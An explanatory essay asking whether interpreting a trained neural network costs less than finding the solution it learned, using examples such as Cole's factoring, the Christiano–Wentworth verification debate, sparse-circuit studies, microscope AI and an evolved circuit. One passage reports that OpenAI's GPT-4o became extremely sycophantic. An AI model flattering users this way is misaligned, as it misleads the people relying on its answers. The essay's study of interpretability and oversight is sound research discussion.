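# Whether interpreting a trained network is easier than discovering the solution it learned

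## What is being compared: finding a solution and understanding it

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The input might encode a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, and the output a guess at what the photograph shows or which word comes next. The output also depends on the network's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each step influences the next. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions or even trillions of parameters. Nobody knows how to choose good values by hand, so developers use a training procedure to set them. The resulting trained network performs the task, but nobody has written down how it does so.

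Interpretability research tries to explain what trained networks compute and why they behave as they do. Whether it is easier to understand how a network's learned solution works than to find that solution through training is unsettled. Some people expect understanding to be easier, some expect it to be harder, and some expect the two to take about the same effort. They don't always mean the same things by "finding" and "understanding", so these terms need to be defined first.

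### How training produces a solution without a description

The usual training procedure is gradient descent. Developers start with random parameters, and after each attempt at the task an algorithm adjusts them to make the correct answer slightly more likely, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. A language model goes through this trillions of times. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the error rises as each parameter increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

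The smallest possible case is a network with one parameter w that outputs w times its input. The training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so a step with η = 0.05 moves w to 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. After more steps w settles at 3, so the network triples its input, although nobody wrote tripling into the training code. Tripling is the learned solution, which means the method that the trained parameters carry out, whether or not anyone can describe it. Anyone can see this method from the value of w, but reading the parameters of a billion-parameter network in the same way gives only a list of a billion numbers.

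Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Its makers can inspect every weight, so in a sense they have a complete description, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

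Engineers understood the numbers in older programs because they had put them there for a reason. Yudkowsky points out in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that the IBM engineers who built Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained what each number inside it meant. Gradient descent adjusts a network's numbers to lower its error, without recording what any of them is for.

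### Finding, checking and explaining: Cole's factors

An example from arithmetic helps to keep three activities apart. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 among the prime numbers. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, showed that it is a product:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The popular version of the story comes from the mathematician Eric Temple Bell. He wrote that Cole walked to the blackboard at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and, without saying a word, worked out 2^67 − 1 by hand, multiplied the two factors beside it, and sat down to vigorous applause. Bell also wrote that when he asked Cole in 1911 how long the work had taken, Cole answered "three years of Sundays." The historian Leo Corry treats this with caution in *Hunting Prime Numbers*. Bell, whose accounts historians tend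 to distrust, seems to be the only source for the three years, and the Society's *Bulletin* does not mention an ovation. Retellings have since increased the figure to twenty years of Sunday afternoons.

The mathematics is better documented. Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) carries a note that he read it to the Society on 31 October 1903, but does not mention how long he took to find the factors. Cole acknowledges in the paper that Édouard Lucas had already announced that the number was composite, contrary to the impression Bell's story leaves. Lucas's method tests whether a number is prime without producing its factors, so mathematicians had good reason to believe that factors existed years before anyone found them.

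Finding the factors was laborious. Cole first collected small quadratic remainders of the number, which are the remainders left when perfect squares are divided by it. Each one rules out about half of the candidate factors. He sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers this way and found no factor. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which factors into (x − y)(x + y). Here each suitable remainder leaves only about a quarter of the candidates for x, and the search ended at x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783. Their difference and their sum are the two factors. The paper doesn't explain how Cole built his table of remainders. Shreevatsa's *How Cole factored 2^67*, an annotated reading of the paper, argues that this stage alone must have taken a great deal of effort, so the claim that the work took years of Sundays is at least believable.

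Checking the answer takes one long multiplication, which can be done in minutes with pencil and paper. This gap between finding and checking has an exact counterpart in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

Neither activity explains why the number has these factors and no others. Cole provided part of an explanation by using known rules about numbers of this type to show that every factor must have the form 1608k + 1 or 1608k + 1207. Both of his factors fit, with k equal to 120,465 for the smaller and 473,780,010 for the larger, but so do an enormous number of candidates that do not divide 2^67 − 1. There may be no explanation for the rest that is much shorter than the calculation itself. The same could be true of some of what networks learn.

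How hard a solution is to find also depends on the tools. Finding Cole's factors by hand took a lot of work, but a computer now finds them in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's short online biography *Frank Nelson Cole*.

### Three comparisons

The same ambiguity affects trained networks. Let the finding cost be the labour or computation that someone spends to obtain a working solution, and the explaining cost the labour or computation that someone spends to explain a solution already in hand. Either cost can fall on people or on machines, and three pairings matter:

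1. People interpreting a trained network, against people inventing a solution to the same task unaided.
2. People interpreting a trained network, against the training run that produced it.
3. An automated search for an explanation, against the training run.

Effort is measured in hours of skilled work when people are compared with people, and in computation when an automated search is compared with training. Comparing people with a training run mixes the two units, so the result depends on how much computer time is counted as equal to an hour of a researcher's work.

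A rule that is easy to write can be hard to find inside a trained network. In the programming language Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A programmer can state this rule in a sentence and code it in a line or two. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes what it took to find the same rule in a language model. In an ordinary network, each neuron, or basic unit, connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve many functions at once. So the researchers trained language models while forcing the vast majority of the weights to zero, which left each neuron a few dozen connections. They then pruned each model to the smallest part that could still do the task.

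The surviving part of the network was small enough to read. One internal channel encodes single quotes and another encodes double quotes. Two neurons use these channels to signal that a quotation mark is present and which kind it is. A later attention step finds the opening mark earlier in the text and copies its kind to the end.

A feature is a property of the input, or of an intermediate result, that a network represents internally, such as "this is a double quote." Usage varies, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers call features, from single neurons to directions in the space of a network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it produces on a given input. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. In the double-quote example, the circuit is the handful of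 channels and connections that closes the quote.

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes in its behaviour. OpenAI's researchers found that the model could still do the task when they removed everything except the circuit, but failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what the part does, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. It can also mislead about how much a part matters, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region.

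For the quotation marks, interpreting the network was much harder than inventing the rule unaided, since the rule fits in a sentence and interpretation took a research project with purpose-built networks. The comparison with training is less clear, because the model picked up the rule while learning to predict Python code in general, and there is no obvious way to say how much of the training compute went into it. An automated search that prunes the trained network may well take less compute than training did, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for either, and a person still has to recognise the algorithm in the circuit that pruning leaves.

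The board game Go gives a different result. Lillicrap and Kording noted in 2019 that people had long tried to distil the game into instructional books, largely without success, while trained networks were beating world champions. Nobody could explain how those networks chose their moves either. Neither the people trying to work out the game themselves nor the people trying to interpret the networks had finished, so this case doesn't show which of those two tasks is easier. But interpretation was plainly behind training, which had already produced a working player.

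### What counts as understanding

All of this assumes agreement about when a network counts as explained, and there is none. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes interpretability as several distinct ideas that researchers need to disentangle before they can make progress. For the question of cost, five standards cover most of what people ask for. They run roughly from weakest to strictest:

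1. Naming features. Someone can point to a part of the network and say what it represents.
2. Predicting behaviour. Someone can say in advance what the network will do with inputs that nobody has tried.
3. Describing the algorithm. Someone can set out the steps by which the network gets from input to output, and say which parts carry out each step.
4. Rebuilding by hand. Someone understands the solution well enough to write it directly, without training, and have it work as well.
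5. Deducing accuracy from the parameters. Someone can work out how often the network will be right from its numbers alone, without running it on samples. Researchers call such a deduction a mechanistic estimate.

Whether explaining a network is easier than finding its solution depends on which of these levels of understanding a person wants. Their order is only rough, because a regular user of a chatbot may predict its answers fairly well without being able to name a single feature. But the lower levels provide less understanding than they seem to. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Hu and colleagues warn that a network can hold information that plays no part in its behaviour, so a correctly named feature may not affect what the network does.

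Following the arithmetic is another separate matter. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives one strict sense of transparency, in which a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The one-parameter network easily meets this standard. But a person can follow each multiplication without learning why the numbers are what they are, as with Cole's factors.

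Weak standards of understanding can still be useful. Yudkowsky describes a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce on a small language model that kept answering that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers had automatically generated English summaries of what made each of the model's internal activations fire. Some of the most active activations were related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, all settings in which 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Naming features and making one intervention were enough to fix this specific mistake. Yudkowsky praised the work and added that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program.

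OpenAI's account of the quotation-mark circuit meets a higher standard because it describes the algorithm, though only for one narrow behaviour. For more complicated behaviours in the same family of models, such as tracking a variable's type, the researchers have only partial explanations, and they say large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

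## The view that understanding a found solution is the easier part

It is natural to think that interpreting a trained network is easier than discovering the solution it learned. The interpreter already has the solution and knows from tests that it works, whereas someone searching for a solution doesn't know where it is or whether one exists. Researchers have mostly argued for this view while discussing other questions, such as whether interpretability has a future or whether people can supervise AI systems, so each argument needs some adjustment to apply here.

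### One object against a vast space

A tiny network with 100 weights, each of which can have one of 16 values, can be set in 16^100 ways, or about 10^120, and perhaps only a few of these do the task. Someone interpreting the trained network has to study just one of them, a list of 100 numbers. The difference is far greater for a network with billions of weights.

However, training takes less computation than the size of the space suggests. Gradient descent follows the slope of the error and never tries most of the settings, so the computation depends on the size of the network and the number of steps rather than the number of possible networks.

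Complexity theory states the contrast more carefully. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input of any length, such as "does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" The class NP contains the decision problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For Cole's number, the certificate is 193,707,721, and checking it takes one division.

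The class P contains the problems that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can ignore w and work out the answer. Most researchers believe that NP also contains harder problems, but nobody has proved it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that Internet security already relies on such a gap, since recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible.

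Training fits the same pattern. Suppose the question is whether any setting of a given network's weights labels at least 95% of a given set of photographs correctly. The trained weights are a certificate for "yes", and we can check them by running the network on the photographs and counting the correct labels. This takes a small fraction of the computation that training took.

But checking a solution shows only how well it works. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while checking that it works is quick. Someone who has checked it still doesn't know how the site stores photographs or decides which ones to show, and would have to read the code to find out. The argument from NP has the same gap. A quick test can establish that a solution works, but somebody still has to find an explanation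 of how it works, and that may take a separate search.

### Christiano and Wentworth on checking

Researchers also disagree about whether checking is generally easy, in a dispute over whether people could hand AI safety research over to AI systems and check the results. Yudkowsky had argued that people couldn't verify such work. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was probably wrong, because in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." Jan Leike makes a similar point about software in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every bug in a large codebase, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug flagged by a language model is real.

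John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, replied with *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition that verification is easier comes from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do, but verifying that a given program halts is hard, because no procedure can decide the question correctly for every program.

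In the comments, Christiano said that most people's intuitions come from everyday experience, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and a user can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program they are unsure about.

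Wentworth thought the everyday cases were a biased sample, since people tend to outsource the work that is easiest to check. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error carried a death sentence. In his view, checking becomes hard when it has to cover every possible input or when an opponent is trying to hide something, so he considered secure software easier to write than to verify. Christiano replied that with a death sentence for errors, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He agreed about arbitrary software, but said a correct report of a specific security flaw is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with concealed misbehaviour, and found the tricks fairly easy for a layperson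 to recognise once someone pointed them out. Wentworth wasn't persuaded, because he thought people would mostly fail to notice the counterexamples even if they were common.

Christiano's argument about specific flaws also depends on how many reports or changes a person has to check. Martin Monperrus argues that human code review worked because people wrote and reviewed code at similar speeds. AI coding assistants now produce plausible code faster than people can review it, and mistakes get through because the code looks right at a glance.

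Two other readers of Wentworth's post described cases closer to interpreting a network. One pointed out that "verification" can mean either deciding whether a program computes a particular function, which no general method can do, or checking a written proof that it does, which is easy. The other brought up semiprimes, which are products of exactly two primes. Anyone can make a large semiprime by multiplying two primes, but a person who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime, unless the maker also hands over the primes. Training produces weights but no explanation of how they work, so an interpreter is like the person who sees only the product.

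Christiano's remedy of sending back whatever is unclear has a counterpart in interpretability. Researchers who can't read an ordinary network can train one that is easier to read, as OpenAI did with the sparse models in which it found the quotation-mark circuit. But the explanation applies to the more readable network, and the ordinary one may work differently.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to this issue. He believes that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For instance, a badly placed screen gives him a sore neck hours later, and he doesn't connect the two. He also couldn't write a formal test for which refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values.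 A commenter objected that Wentworth was now attacking the claim that verification is easy, when the original claim was that it is easier than generation. Noticing everything wrong with a chair may be hard but still much easier than building a better one.

Likewise, evidence that interpreting a trained network is very difficult doesn't refute the view that it is easier than finding the solution, because finding the solution may have been even harder. But the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky doesn't support that view either, because they are arguing about checking. Christiano discusses interpretability separately in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about it, but agrees that it seems like a hard problem and that many people are unreasonably optimistic.

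### Full access to the network

Researchers who interpret neural networks can inspect what they study more closely than almost any other scientist can. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, lists the reasons his job struck him as much easier than a neuroscientist's.

Neuroscientists can record from only some of the neurons in a brain, and for a limited number of stimuli. A researcher studying an artificial network can record how every neuron responds to millions of images, without noise, and can return to the same neurons later. Mapping the connections in a brain is a major undertaking, and even a complete map wouldn't show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. In an artificial network, all the weights are available. Olah writes that someone willing to look can read algorithms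 directly off them, although he admits that this is tricky.

Many image networks also use the same weights at every position in the picture, so copies of one edge detector cover the whole image. Olah says this often reduces the number of distinct neurons in the early stages by a factor of 10,000 or more. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons. Early vision in InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, has about 1,000 even when defined very broadly, few enough for researchers to study every one.

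Working out what a neuron responds to is also easier. A neuron that fires for pictures of dogs' heads might be detecting only an ear, or a parting in the fur. An algorithm can start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to make the neuron fire more. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron must be detecting the whole head, and if only an eye appears, it probably responds to eyes. Olah warns that the result also depends on the constraints researchers place on the image.

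Researchers can also switch off any neuron or set it to any value. Olah cites one project that removed trees and windows from generated images this way, and another that made an agent blind to a particular enemy without harming its other abilities. In a third, Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and inserted it into a model. They came close to meeting the standard of rebuilding a solution by hand for that part of the network.

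Finally, many groups can study the same network. Olah's collaborators all know neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector, so each group can build on what others have found. A neuroscientist's colleagues can't go back to the same neuron in the same animal, and even the original team soon loses access to it. Olah also mentions that experiments on networks raise fewer moral problems than experiments on animals.

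Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, uses a similar comparison to argue against the view that the best models are bound to be uninterpretable. He writes that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves," so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists don't seem daunted by their task. Potts allows that current methods may fail to deliver the insights people need, but he is optimistic that researchers will find better ones.

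People designed the network's layout and training procedure, but nobody designed the weights. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agrees that data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from biological ones. But in *The Urgency of Interpretability* he also repeats a favourite remark of Olah's, that developers grow these systems more than they build them.

The larger difficulty is that Olah and Potts compare artificial networks with brains and organisms. If they are right, explaining a network is easier than explaining a brain, but it could still be harder than training the network. Full access helps training too, since gradient descent uses the exact value of every weight and calculates at each step how the error depends on it. Access gives people interpreting a network a greater advantage over people inventing a solution, because the inventors have no working example to take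 apart.

Potts also describes a case in which people solved a real problem without using this access much, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows. OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and traced its causes through informal analysis, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. No public account mentions a circuit or particular weights. The developers may not have needed a mechanistic explanation, but nothing in the case suggests that finding one would have been easier.

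### Simple structure inside complicated systems

Access to a network's insides would be most useful if what it revealed were simple. Many ideas that were hard to discover look simple once explained, and some researchers expect the same of the insides of networks. In an online discussion about mechanistic models, one participant said he had entered biology twelve years earlier expecting living systems to be fundamentally messy, but found them far less so. He thought the same had happened with neural networks. Many people had expected that the kind of structure Olah's group later found wouldn't exist, he said, yet relatively simple structure turned up whenever researchers looked closely, though it often differed from what people had guessed.

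A researcher who had worked on interpretability replied that this hadn't been his experience. He accepted that there might be short explanations nobody had found yet. In his opinion, the work of Olah's group is evidence against both the idea that networks are completely uninterpretable and the idea that interpreting them is extremely easy. Beyond that, he thought people's expectations rest mostly on their prior beliefs or on evidence from other fields.

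He also suggested measuring simplicity by how long an explanation must be to account for a given level of performance. In his invented example, a language model with 100 billion parameters has a prediction error of 2 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), and people can write a readable 300-kilobyte manual that achieves 2.5. If the error is per word, 2 nats corresponds to typically giving the right next word a probability of about 13.5%, and 2.5 nats to about 8.2%. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 200 gigabytes, so the manual would be more than 600,000 times shorter while losing only part of the performance. Nobody has written such a manual for a large language model.

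Findings from inside networks partly support each side. According to Amodei, early work on image networks found a car detector that responds to wheels below the body of a car, a mechanism that is easy to follow. When Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they found some neurons that were just as clear, but the vast majority were an "incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts." The models stored more concepts than they had neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition.

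Anthropic later found combinations of neurons that represent cleaner concepts, including more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. A person who spent one minute on each of 30 million features would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. So each part of a network can be simple while the whole remains enormous, and the work needed to explain it depends on how much of it someone needs to understand.

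Olah seems to have expected something like this. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, based on a series of conversations with him, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) reports that Olah imagined turning a network back into code that people can read, as an engineer might recover source code from a finished program. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would still be faithful to the network and understandable to people willing to put in the effort.

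### Microscope AI

If people can read what a network has learned, they may learn things they didn't know. Olah proposed using networks this way, an approach called microscope AI. Developers would train a network to predict a large body of data, then use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned about the world. People would act on that knowledge, and the network itself would take no actions. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate, which provides users with translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language the system has picked up. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes microscope AI.

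The idea is useful in science. Amodei notes that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but people often can't understand the patterns behind the predictions, so they gain no biological insight from them. He cites recent papers as evidence that interpretability can help. In chess, researchers have taught strong players a few concepts from the AlphaZero network.

Microscope AI presupposes that people can afford to explain what a network learned, but not that explaining it costs less than training the network. Let D be the cost of people discovering the knowledge unaided, T the cost of training the network and E the cost of explaining what it learned, all in money. The method is worth using when T + E < D. Suppose that training costs $10 million, explaining costs $50 million and unaided discovery would cost $100 million. Microscope AI then saves $40 million, even though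 explaining the network cost five times as much as training it. Its success would therefore show that interpreting a network can cost less than discovering the same knowledge unaided, but not whether interpreting costs less than training.

The proposal also requires that people be able to grasp the network's concepts. Hubinger reports Olah's hypothesis that this depends on how capable the network is. In his account, very simple models are easy to interpret, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they cannot represent the right concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. More powerful models become clearer again, and Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the earlier, weaker AlexNet. He expected the improvement to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which networks would use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. Hubinger thinks the decline after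 that point might disappear if AI systems helped interpret the networks. The hypothesis dates from 2019, before Anthropic's researchers encountered superposition in language models. The jumbled neurons they found there are a reason to doubt that more capable networks are always easier to interpret.

A microscope would have to compete with simply using the network. Someone who acts directly on the network's predictions needs T and what it takes to run the network, but can skip E. According to Hubinger, Olah generally agreed that this made microscopes unlikely to be competitive. Olah still had some hope that machine learning researchers might come to value understanding more, and Hubinger adds that a coalition far enough ahead of its rivals might be able to do the extra work for some time.

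## The view that analysing a network is harder than producing it

The opposite view is older than today's networks. In *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about simple machines, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg proposed a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention." *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's page about simulating the machines, explains that guessing a machine's structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way. Other writers have since made related arguments about trained networks, and two experiments on electronic chips show how far analysis can fall short even when the analyst can measure everything.

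### Braitenberg's vehicles

Vehicle 2 in the book is a cart with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. More light on a sensor makes its motor run faster. In version 2a, each sensor drives the motor on its own side. A lamp ahead and to the left speeds up the left wheel, so the cart swings right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades. In version 2b, the wires cross, so the same lamp speeds up the right wheel. The cart swings left and runs into the lamp at increasing speed.

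Braitenberg invites readers to watch the carts as if they were animals. In passages quoted in teaching notes from the University of Sussex, he calls 2a a coward and 2b aggressive, because 2b hits lamps "as if it wanted to destroy them." If light slows the motors instead, the cart with uncrossed wires comes to rest facing the lamp and appears to love it. Each cart has only two wires, with no part that recognises lamps or decides to flee, but an observer who sees only the movements might look for such parts.

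Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a student exercise, reproduces Braitenberg's main reason for thinking that analysis is harder. Many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour, so nobody can tell for certain which one is responsible without looking inside. He adds that people tend to overestimate the complexity of a mechanism they analyse. The exercise asks students to test this tendency on three observers, who watch three robots running the same light-seeking program, two of which carry light bulbs on their backs. The students note whether the observers attribute desires to the robots, or more elaborate controls than they have.

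According to *How does this relate to Minds and Machines?*, a student project page about the book, Braitenberg's other reason was that working back from behaviour to mechanism requires a search, while working forward from a mechanism is straightforward.

Neither half of the law fits trained networks very well. Braitenberg's analyst can only observe the machine from outside, but anyone with a copy of a network can inspect all of its parameters. His inventor has an easy job because he connects some wires and watches what happens, with no particular behaviour in mind. Someone who needed a cart that circled every lamp at a distance of exactly one metre would have to search for the right wiring. Training is more like that search, since developers choose the behaviour first.

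Even looking inside a system doesn't fully settle which of many possible mechanisms produces its behaviour. *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (Marom, Meir and colleagues, 2009) describes a real version of Vehicle 2.

The vehicle was a Lego robot whose two ultrasonic sensors sent signals to a large network of cultured cortical neurons. A computer program recorded the order in which eight of the neurons first fired after each stimulus, used that order to determine which side the nearest obstacle was on, and steered the robot away. The robot avoided obstacles for the full 1,500 seconds of the demonstration.

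The team then imagined a neurophysiologist who doesn't know about the firing order and suspects that the neurons encode the obstacle's side in their total activity over time. They tested this idea on recordings from about 60 neurons. Given only the network's total spike count in each five-millisecond interval, a standard classifier identified the correct eye about 90% of the time on data it hadn't been trained on. Total activity therefore carried information about the obstacle's side, but the steering program never used it. Most physiologists would still take the result as strong support for the idea. Changing the total activity while preserving the order of the first spikes would have exposed the mistake, because the robot would have steered just as before.

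### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied a range of neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The chip was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical one ran the Atari games console. Hobbyists had already dissolved the packaging of several chips, photographed the silicon and reconstructed how all 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours, and studied the chip while it started each one.

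They knew what a good answer would look like, since computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. Registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit combines them. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. They were testing whether the methods would lead anyone towards this description.

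The first analysis used the wiring diagram. An algorithm grouped transistors by their pattern of connections and found several "types", including one that stores state and one that controls access to the registers. These groups reflect real structure, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping doesn't reveal how the processor computes.

Next they damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a particular game may happen to depend on one of them while it starts. A researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude instead that some transistors are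 specific to Donkey Kong.

Recordings of activity were just as misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting brightness. Pairs of transistors showed little correlation, yet a model that treated transistors as independent failed badly at predicting the joint activity of 64 of them. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

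Two more elaborate methods recovered some true facts. Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that stores results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors with six signals found the chip's two-phase clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Neither result explains what the processor does with the numbers it reads.

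This is good evidence that complete data and the ability to damage any part aren't enough to produce an explanation. It is weaker evidence that explaining the chip takes more work than inventing it. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, and Jonas and Kording don't estimate how long a determined group would need to work it out. They also applied the methods in a standard way and didn't pursue hypotheses of their own. They say it would have helped to know to look for adders, to control exactly which instruction the chip was running, or to use methods that search for a hierarchy of parts.

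Interpretability researchers have since adopted some of these improvements. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020, three years after the chip study. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that researchers must confirm a candidate circuit's function by intervening on it. OpenAI's researchers did this for the quotation-mark circuit, going further than the damage experiments on the chip.

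But the newer methods still share much with the older ones. *Mechanistic?* notes that many researchers now use the term for any inspection of a model's insides, even without a causal claim. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange between neuroscience and machine learning, points out that interpretability researchers borrowed or reinvented neuroscience techniques such as tuning curves and ablation, and inherited their problems. An intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and they can sometimes change a behaviour by editing weights outside the part that supposedly controls it. Jonas and Kording suggested testing new methods on processors, because the right answer is known. Testing current techniques this way would be fairer than judging them by the 2017 results.

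### A circuit that nobody designed

The 6502 has adders and registers because engineers think in those terms, which helps people analyse it. Adrian Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex removed this advantage by having an evolutionary algorithm design the circuit. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how the algorithm configured a corner of 10 × 10 cells on a chip that software can reconfigure. A string of 1,800 bits specified each candidate circuit. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

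Telling the tones apart would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of the better circuits, with some recombination and an average of 2.7 random changes each. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, its output looked perfect on the oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100.

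Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. Testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations takes about two weeks at five seconds per test, which fits his report that the experiment lasted two to three weeks. He was working on another project at the time, so the run took none of his time, although setting it up did. Earlier attempts had failed because the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it.

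He then traced the connections to find out which cells mattered, and found that only about half of the circuit could affect the output. Next, he fixed as many cells as he could at constant values without harming performance, which left a working core of 32. Some cells in this core had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. When he loaded the same design onto another area of the chip, its score fell by about 7%.

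Analysts later explained much of the circuit, but not how it measures the length of a pulse. The circuit responds to how long each high pulse of the input lasts, which is 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, all its feedback loops settle into a fixed state, and the analysts could detect no activity until the pulse ended. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output correctly reflected how long the pulse had been. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. The analysts ruled out several explanations, including heat from the circuit itself, and guessed that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

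They did understand how the rest of the circuit turned this small leftover effect into a steady output. They also showed that every high pulse resets the circuit to the same logical state, so it is very unlikely to start to malfunction after running for a long time. An engineer deciding whether to use the circuit would care about that reliability, even without knowing where the timing comes from.

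Thompson's circuit is the clearest example here of a solution that took longer to explain than to find. An unattended machine search produced it in two or three weeks, and skilled people still couldn't fully explain it after a long series of tests. However, the part they couldn't explain lay in the physics of one particular chip. A trained network's calculations follow from its code and parameters, and another computer can repeat them, so the network has no equivalent of a hidden capacitance.

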